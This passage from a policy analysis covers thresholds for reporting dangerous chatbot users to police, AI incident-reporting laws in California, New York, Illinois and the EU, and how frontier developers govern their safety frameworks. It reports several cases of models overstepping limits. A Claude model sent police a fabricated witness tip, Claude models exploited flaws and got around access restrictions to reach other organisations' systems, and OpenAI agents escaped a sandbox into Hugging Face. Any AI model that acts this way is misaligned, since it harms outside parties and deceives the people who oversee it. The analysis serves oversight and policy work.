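Anthropic has also reported users. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two voluntary reports to police within six weeks. In the first, in San Francisco in August 2026, a user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive, whereas the people in danger in Tumbler Ridge were strangers to OpenAI. Anthropic's report wasn't necessarily wrong, but a company has an obvious reason to set a lower threshold for threats against its own people.

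People who make threats to a chatbot may be joking, and staff who have only a transcript can't hear their tone. If the San Francisco user was joking, the report was a false positive as defined here, and the user would have had to explain the joke to the police. Reporting could still have been the right decision, because a threshold low enough to catch real attackers will also catch some people who are joking.

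The second report concerned a Florida woman who allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later mentioned getting a new gun, according to a Tom's Hardware report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). Anthropic's human reviewers flagged the conversation. Deputies arrested her at home (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*), and she faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The reported conversation included a target and possibly a means, so it would have partly met even a strict test.

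A company could publish how often its reports to police lead to charges, but that figure would be a rough guide to precision at best. The Florida report led to a charge, but prosecutors can charge somebody for making a threat without showing that the person would have carried it out. A report that leads to no charge may still have been correct. Police may let a dangerous person go for lack of evidence, and if a visit from officers persuades somebody to abandon an attack, the case may look exactly like a false alarm.

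Brinsa found no published threshold for either of Anthropic's reports. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the company applied the same standard to a threat against its chief executive and a threat against a sheriff's office.

### Reports that the law requires

AI companies have much less discretion over child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services that become aware of apparent cases to report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which makes the reports available to police. Canada also has a reporting law. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day.

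| | Child sexual abuse material | Threats of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when a company must report | Legislators | The company |
| What staff have to judge | Whether the material appears illegal | Whether the user will attack someone |
| OpenAI's count for January to June 2026 | 126,597 | None on its transparency page |
| Error rate | None on its transparency page | None on its transparency page |

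Legislators can write a firm rule for this material because having or sharing it is already a crime, whatever the user does next. Software can also identify some of it by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. But a reviewer who reads a violent conversation has to guess whether the user will act on it, and most people who write such things never will.

The 28 "emergency requests" listed on the same page are governments' requests to OpenAI for data, not OpenAI's reports about violent users. The April post doesn't give the number of referrals either, and describes the cases that get a deeper investigation only as a "limited subset". In the invented example, outsiders would not see the 106 reports or the 10,000 flags they came from.

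OpenAI could publish the number of flags, deeper investigations and police reports without identifying anyone. It could also ask police forces what each report led to. Finding out what happened to the people it considered reporting but didn't would probably also require police help, and would intrude further on people who may have done nothing wrong.

### What the lawsuits ask courts to decide

Victims' families began suing OpenAI within weeks of the shooting. In March, the parents of a critically wounded girl alleged that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack (Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). Relatives of seven other victims sued in April, blaming OpenAI for releasing a defective product as well as for failing to warn the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). The week before the April suits, Sam Altman had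 written to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

On 2 September, students, teachers and others who had been at the shooting filed 30 more complaints in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI's executives of caring more about the company's public image than about public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's government sued on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). To test that claim, a court would have to consider what officers could have done in June 2025 with the evidence OpenAI had then.

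In a lawsuit over a missed attack, the court sees one flagged account but not the thousands of others that staff correctly dismissed. In the invented example, the looser criteria would have caught three more attackers. If the company kept the strict criteria, those attackers' victims could sue, while the 90 harmless users it spared would have no reason to appear in court. To judge whether the company's threshold was reasonable, a court would need to know how many similar accounts the company had seen and how a lower threshold would have affected their owners.

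Large damages would give AI companies a reason to report more people. People who were reported could in principle sue too, but some would never learn who had reported them, and it would be hard to win large damages for a frightening hour with the police. A company that considered only its legal costs would therefore worry much more about false negatives than about false positives. Some of that imbalance is right given what is at stake, but courts could push companies well past the point where further reports start to do more harm than good.

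### Bill C-34 leaves the threshold to companies

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. As introduced, it doesn't require AI companies to tell the police about dangerous users, and it sets no standard for when they should.

*Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026), an analysis by a Canadian law professor, credits the government with resisting pressure after the shooting to make reports to the police mandatory. Geist had argued in March that mandatory reporting would damage privacy and encourage companies to monitor their users. He preferred to make companies disclose their reporting policies, as Bill C-34 does. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that all regulated services, including chatbots, would have to describe how they decide to alert the police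 and disclose how often they do.

Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* quotes the clause for social media. The clause requires a company to disclose its criteria and processes, "if any", so a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. It covers content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury. That threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, which is an imminent and credible risk, but it only determines what content the disclosure must cover. Companies could still use a higher threshold for reports to the police.

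Companies would therefore define the threshold, at least at first. The bill also lets future regulations add measures for when a chatbot user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody. The quoted text doesn't rule out a duty to call the police, so cabinet or the Commission might be able to create one without a new law. Geist notes that a five-year statutory review would recommend whether to impose such a duty. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) warns that the bill's provisions could take years to come into force, so any duty resulting from that review might not exist until the 2030s.

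The disclosures would help, but they would leave out most of what an outsider needs to estimate a cost ratio. A company in the invented example would have to disclose that it made 106 reports, but not that six of them concerned real attackers or that four other attackers went unreported. Under the social media clause, the Commission would also learn the circumstances of each report, but the company would have to omit them from the version it publishes. This protects investigations and privacy but leaves the public with little more than the number of reports.

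Some critics expect the bill to increase surveillance anyway. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, give AI companies a strong incentive to be overcautious. The bill as introduced doesn't penalise a company merely for deciding against a police report. But once companies publish their counts of police reports, a company with a low count may look negligent after an attack, which gives its managers a reason to report more.

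The bill does set one threshold for dangerous conversations. When a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to harm themselves, a chatbot would have to interrupt immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. A needless interruption does much less harm than a needless police visit, so it can be right to interrupt on weaker evidence. Suppose a needless visit does 100 times as much harm as a needless interruption, but an interruption is only a tenth as likely as a visit to prevent an attack. The chatbot should then interrupt at about a tenth of the probability of danger that would justify calling the police. The rule may also interrupt novelists writing about violence, and a determined attacker can ignore the crisis service.

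A duty to report would also raise constitutional questions. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Charter Statement tabled by the government on 19 October, lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the main rights that the bill engages. According to the statement, a law authorising a search must strike "an appropriate balance" between privacy and the state's interest, and must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. This test covers both kinds of error but sets no ratio between them, so a judge applying it to the invented example could accept 17 harmless users per attacker or reject 3.

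That protection limits the state, so it may help users less when a company volunteers a conversation than when a law forces the company to hand it over. By leaving the decision to companies, the government avoids defending a reporting duty in court, but users depend more on each company's policy.

Parliament could still change this. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when defending the bill before a House of Commons committee in late November. If MPs add a duty to report, they will have to decide how likely an attack must be before a company has to call the police, or leave that decision to the Commission.

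## Laws on when an AI incident must be reported

Under Canada's Bill C-34, companies decide when a user is dangerous enough to report. For incidents caused by the AI models themselves, legislatures in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have set rules on which ones a developer must report to the government. A false positive here is a report of something trivial, which wastes the time of the people who write it and the officials who read it, while a false negative is a serious event that no official hears about.

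### Five rules compared

California's rule comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York's from its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both cover only frontier models, which California defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The details for Illinois come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May. The enacted law, *Public Act 104-0538*, has the same harm threshold for a catastrophe.

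Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can fulfil it.

| Rule | What the developer has to report | How sure it has to be | Deadline | Maximum penalty for silence |
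|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | It has discovered an incident | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents", defined much as in California | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same four kinds as California | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
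| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | A causal link is reasonably likely | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Each member state sets its own |
| EU code of practice | Much the same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | A causal link is reasonably likely | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None under the code, but up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act |

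All three states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Waiting for somebody to get hurt

The definition of an incident affects the balance of errors more than anything else in these laws, because no deadline or penalty applies to an event outside it. California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
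2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
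4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Only the fourth covers near misses. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to California under this law until somebody got hurt. By then it might be too late to limit the damage, and the injury might be impossible to trace to the theft. The EU's code handles this case better because it requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days.

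The narrow definition also fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. California's legislators wrote that timely reports let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge, and the New York State Senate published similar reasoning with its amendment to the RAISE Act. For early warning, a government needs reports of events that could have caused harm, and most of those events injure nobody.

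Requiring developers to report near misses would produce many more false positives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers had 1,000 near misses a year and that a report on one of them would let officials prevent a serious incident. A legislature that excludes near misses is then treating that incident as less than about 1,000 times as bad as a needless report. If each report takes two people half a day, 1,000 reports take 1,000 working days, or about four or five people's time for a year. That is a small amount of work to prevent an incident that might kill somebody. The exclusion is easier to defend if near-miss reports rarely prevent anything, or if officials would receive too many to notice the important one.

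### How sure, and how soon

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, New York's 72-hour period starts earlier, when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) identifies the deadline and the reasonable-belief standard as the main differences between the two states' reporting rules.

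Suppose a hospital patient is injured, and the developer of a frontier model estimates from the logs a 60% chance that the model caused the injury while out of the developer's control. In New York, the developer probably has to report within three days. In California, it could argue that it suspects an incident but hasn't discovered one, and keep investigating. If developers reported every such case at once, four in ten reports would be false positives. If they waited until they were certain, almost no reports would be false positives, but officials might warn other hospitals weeks later than they could have.

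California and Illinois both let developers amend a report when they learn more, so mistakes in early reports are easy to correct. This makes it reasonable to ask for reports on weaker evidence, just as an AI agent's monitor can reasonably pause tasks more readily when the user can resume them.

A company that operates in all three states will have to meet the strictest rule. Once it has written a report for New York within 72 hours, it has little reason to wait another 12 days before reporting to California. The New York deadline may therefore become the standard in practice for large American developers once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

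### Who judges, and what silence costs

Under all five rules, the developer is the first to judge whether an event must be reported. It has the logs, and in the three states its report has to explain why the event qualifies. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists this explanation among the required contents in New York, along with the date and a short description. Officials can disagree with a developer's report, but they can't review a decision not to report unless they learn about the event another way.

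The laws allow members of the public to report incidents, though outsiders will rarely see one that happens inside a company. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks if they tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the law. Either kind of report could lead the state's attorney general to sue.

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but only if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The maximum fine per violation is therefore less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under this law if they don't.

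The larger the penalty, the less sure a self-interested company needs to be that an event qualifies before it reports it. Suppose that a report costs the company $20,000 in staff time, and that the state would discover one in ten unreported incidents and win the full $1 million each time. Staying silent about a real incident then costs the company $100,000 on average, so it will report if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the event qualifies. New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. If the penalty were $10 million, the same company would report if it thought the chance was above 2%.

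None of the three states penalises a developer for reporting too much. California does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. It also exempts reports from its public records law, so an unnecessary report is unlikely to cause bad publicity. The penalties therefore encourage developers to report borderline events, but few events are borderline under the definitions.

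### Who argued for a higher or lower bar

New York legislators first chose a much broader definition. The original RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists some of the events it covered, such as unauthorised access to a model's weights or a model acting autonomously without a user's request.

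Lawmakers passed that bill in June 2025. After lobbying by the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul asked lawmakers to scale it back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She signed the original in December on the understanding that they would make the changes the following year. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, reports that the 2026 amendment aligned some key definitions with California's but kept the 72-hour deadline. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation.

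*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggests that matching California's law could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states at once. But California's law already existed, so New York could match it only by adopting its narrower definition. In this way, the first state to legislate can set a threshold for the others, much as old cutoffs persist in the laboratory procedures that Magnus describes.

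In California, three advocacy groups pushed for reporting. An analysis published by the California Legislature names them, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the sources of the bill, SB-53. In the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the Center for AI Safety argued that governments need to know about critical incidents. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "light-touch" and narrower than its predecessor. At that stage, the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the casualty threshold to 50 and counted serious injuries as well as deaths.

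The Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. They wanted a national policy instead, so they objected to California setting any threshold. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but supported the bill because it didn't want to wait for Washington. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the last amendments.

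Anthropic had a more direct role in Illinois, where it gave input on the amendments, as did the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI and Senate Republicans, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites Capitol News Illinois. One result was a clause stating that the law gives private parties no right to sue over violations, which leaves penalties to the state's attorney general. The Daily Herald quotes the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, comparing AI to cars, electricity and air travel, where the government built safeguards so that people could trust a risky technology. His comparison supports having a reporting rule, but it doesn't address whether the rule should cover near misses, for which air travel has a reporting system.

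### The Philadelphia murder tip

An incident in July 2026 shows how much these definitions leave out. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in its tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing somebody "matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

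Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

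The table applies each definition to the tip, ignoring where it happened and when each law took effect.

| Rule | Would Anthropic have had to report the tip? |
|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No. It injured nobody, and the model deceived the police, not Anthropic |
| New York's original bill | Probably not, but Anthropic would have had to consider it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No. A model in an internal test isn't a high-risk system on the market, and the tip did no serious harm |
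| EU code of practice | No. The tip did no serious harm |

New York's original bill comes closest to requiring a report, because nobody had asked Haiku to invent a witness. But Anthropic had asked it to carry out tasks on web pages, so it was partly following instructions, and a fake tip is weak evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe. The state laws might not have applied to Haiku, because it is a small model and may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California encourages developers to report critical incidents involving models below that threshold but doesn't require it.

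The model's behaviour would have been the same if the spam filter had missed the tip. But if detectives had then gone to the street it named and an officer had injured an innocent man, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. Its lawyers could have argued that a badly instructed model was not out of control. In the EU, a wrongful arrest might have counted as a breach of fundamental rights. Under a threshold based on harm, whether the government hears about a model's behaviour can therefore depend on luck.

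A state that required a report every time a model wrongly submitted a web form could receive thousands of them, so Anthropic should not necessarily have had to report this tip to an emergency agency. The Philadelphia police most needed to know about it. Under California's law and the Illinois amendment, incident reports go to state officials, and the developer doesn't generally have to tell the organisation whose system the model used. A duty to tell that organisation could have a much lower threshold, because a false positive would mean little more than an unnecessary email.

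Anthropic did more than these laws would have required. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, also disclosed that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved, briefed the White House on those cases and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It described the real-world impact as minimal. That may be right, but it is the developer's own judgement, and the company withheld details to protect the organisations involved.

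The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been a harder case, because a model had escaped its sandbox. If the break-in injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if the model had deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that a test of hacking skills was meant to provoke that sort of behaviour.

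### Incidents that nobody has found

Every deadline in the table starts when the developer learns something. If Anthropic had found the Philadelphia tip on 1 October, it would have told the police within 15 days of discovery but not within 72 hours. The 75 days before 1 October would not have counted toward either deadline.

A longer delay became public in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, so the company didn't find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August.

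Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which works out to about 2.3 million transcripts reviewed for each incident. Few companies would search this thoroughly unprompted, and a law whose deadline starts at discovery gives them no extra reason to. A thorough search may uncover incidents that a developer has to report and would not otherwise have known about.

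New York's reasonable-belief standard helps a little, because a developer can't ignore facts it has already learned, but unread logs probably don't count as such facts. California requires large developers to publish and follow a description of how they identify critical incidents, so a company that promised regular searches would have to carry them out. Legislators could go further by setting a maximum time between an event and its discovery, at least for tests in which a model has internet access.

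### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after an ambiguous clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

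In 1975 the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

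The Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Analysts screen all of them, pass urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, and analyse only a portion in depth. Most reports describe something minor, but this does little harm because a false positive takes an analyst only a few minutes and doesn't ground an aircraft. Airlines must also immediately notify accident investigators of accidents and a short list of serious events, such as a fire in flight, whether or not anyone was hurt.

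Aviation therefore has a narrow mandatory reporting rule enforced with penalties, and a broad voluntary program that protects people who report from penalties. The American AI laws have only mandatory rules, which are narrower than aviation's because they mostly require a report only after an injury. If a state added a voluntary channel for events like the Philadelphia tip, it wouldn't have to decide exactly how serious a near miss must be, because developers could report anything instructive and officials could sort the reports.

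The system would be harder to copy in AI. Removing names protects a pilot among hundreds of thousands, but anyone who follows the industry could guess which of a handful of developers had reported a model escaping its sandbox. Large AI companies also worry more about lawsuits and bad press than about losing a licence, so waiving a $1 million fine might not persuade them to report. Protecting individual engineers who report, as aviation protects individual pilots, might work better.

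Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people kept quiet. Unlike airlines in the 1970s, AI developers can search complete records of what their models did, as Anthropic did in August, and report how many transcripts they checked as well as what they found.

### What the states have published

No state has yet had to publish how many reports it has received. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual summary by 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports. The register listed no summary as filed as of August 2026. New York's first summary is due in 2028, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, and the Illinois amendment sets a date of 2029. Article 73 doesn't require EU authorities to publish a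 count.

California's summary will contain only anonymised totals, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A total of zero for 2026 could mean that no model hurt anyone, that developers didn't look for incidents, or that they found some and decided that none qualified. To tell which, the state would need to know how many events each developer considered reporting and why it rejected them. The law doesn't require developers to record this information.

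## Who has the final say and what must be published

A developer that finds an incident in its own logs is the first to judge whether it has to report it. It has even more freedom over its other thresholds, such as the test score at which a model counts as dangerous, because neither the American states nor the EU sets them. At the largest companies, a few senior people decide. Their published policies differ in how clearly they identify those people, who can overrule them and what the company has to disclose.

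### Inside the three companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence on each new model and recommends what to do. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk, though the board can reverse that decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without their advice, so the group can't "filibuster" a release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This tells the group to avoid false positives, but the framework doesn't specify how many are acceptable to prevent one missed danger.

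Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if it depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether a decision depends heavily on that argument.

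It is less clear who has the final say at Google. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and a council on advanced AI that includes senior managers and members of the parent company's board. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company's safety framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

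| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | Internal and, "as needed", external experts |
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Who can overrule them under the policy | The board | The board and the trust, if the decision depends heavily on marginal risk | Not specified |

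A board can usually also dismiss the chief executive, but that power may be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, in a dispute about his candour rather than a safety threshold. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

None of the three policies gives anyone outside the company a general veto. Anthropic comes closest to inviting outside criticism. The trust must approve its external reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements. A review is compulsory, though still only advisory, when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold.

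Governments can overrule a company. The US government's export controls in June led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

### Rewriting the standard

Whoever can change the policy also has some control over every decision made under it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, changes go through the same process as releases, so the person who decides whether a model meets the standard also sets the standard, unless the board intervenes.

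When a company drops a risk from its safety framework, no test result for that risk can trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI dropped persuasion in its 2025 revision, saying the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the document.

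The timing of a rewrite matters too. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of any model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical models. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when it announced in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It described Astra's safeguards on 1 September and released the model two days later. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but OpenAI decided what counted as adequate while it had a model waiting for release.

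Accounts also differ on who was doing the assessments by then. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### When a rival is less careful

All three companies have rules that let a competitor's behaviour affect their own standards. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

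A sound argument for such a clause is that an error should count only for the extra harm it does, a point Kaivanto and Steel make about untreatable diseases. Suppose OpenAI thinks that helping an attacker is normally 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless user. If nine in ten attackers would otherwise get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a miss by OpenAI adds, on average, a tenth as much harm. The ratio falls to 100, and the best cutoff rises from a 0.1% chance of danger to about 1%.

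Every company can make this argument about the others, so two developers that would each have kept strict filters on their own could both loosen them, each citing the other. OpenAI has promised to stay stricter than the rival, which limits how far it could loosen its own filters in response. The required public announcement also gives critics a chance to object.

The Safety Advisory Group can also accept weaker safeguards less visibly, without anyone formally invoking the clause, and then neither protection applies. This can happen because the group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a similar consideration, on the reasoning that releasing Google's model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections.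 In that case, Google doesn't require its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic made the largest change. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to holding back a model if it couldn't. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

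It now promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research in two situations:

1. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

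Neither promise applies if several companies are close and one of them is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, which is likely because companies keep much of that evidence secret. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason to wait if it was uncertain about its own model, but the new policy removes the obligation to wait if it is uncertain about other companies' models. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and its six-week training delay in November shows that it sometimes pauses without being obliged to.

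*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, argues that the old commitment was never as binding as people thought, because the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key promises if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is true, but breaking a public promise damages a company's reputation, which gives it a reason to keep the promise even when that is inconvenient. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considers it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company won't follow, but warns that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Both points seem right. The new policy describes more accurately what Anthropic would do under pressure, so it gives outsiders less to rely on.

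### What developers have to publish

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework. The EU's voluntary code of practice has a similar requirement.

| Rule | What the public gets | Outside check | Error rates required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | A framework, plus a summary of the risk assessments for each new frontier model | None, but the developer has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators | No |
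| New York, from January 2027 | A similar framework | None | No |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | A similar framework | Annual independent audit, from 2028 | No |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | No |

California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer can define those thresholds in words rather than numbers. The EU code goes further and asks developers to justify their criteria for accepting risk, although the full justification goes to the EU's AI Office and the public may see only a summary. The code also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice (METR, 2025). None of these rules requires a developer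 to publish how many harmless requests its filters block, how many dangerous ones they miss, or why it considers that balance right.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both California's law and the EU code, shows how little detail a compliant document can give. OpenAI says its tiers for biological and chemical weapons quantify what a model can do, but each tier is a verbal description such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. The framework mentions test scores fixed in advance but does not list them. OpenAI also says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it gives neither the estimates nor the level of risk it would accept. Outsiders know about the 31% cutoff on OpenAI's virology test because the company gave more detail elsewhere.

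The law has still had some effect. The EU code requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so the new document covers that risk, which is closely related to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to the risk exploratory and hasn't set tiers for it.

OpenAI also kept the older framework alongside the new document. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, and OpenAI has designated the new document as that framework. A promise that appears only in the older framework, which is stricter and voluntary, is therefore probably harder to enforce. Anthropic likewise handles legal requirements in separate documents. GovAI's critique of Google tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision to keep everything in one document.

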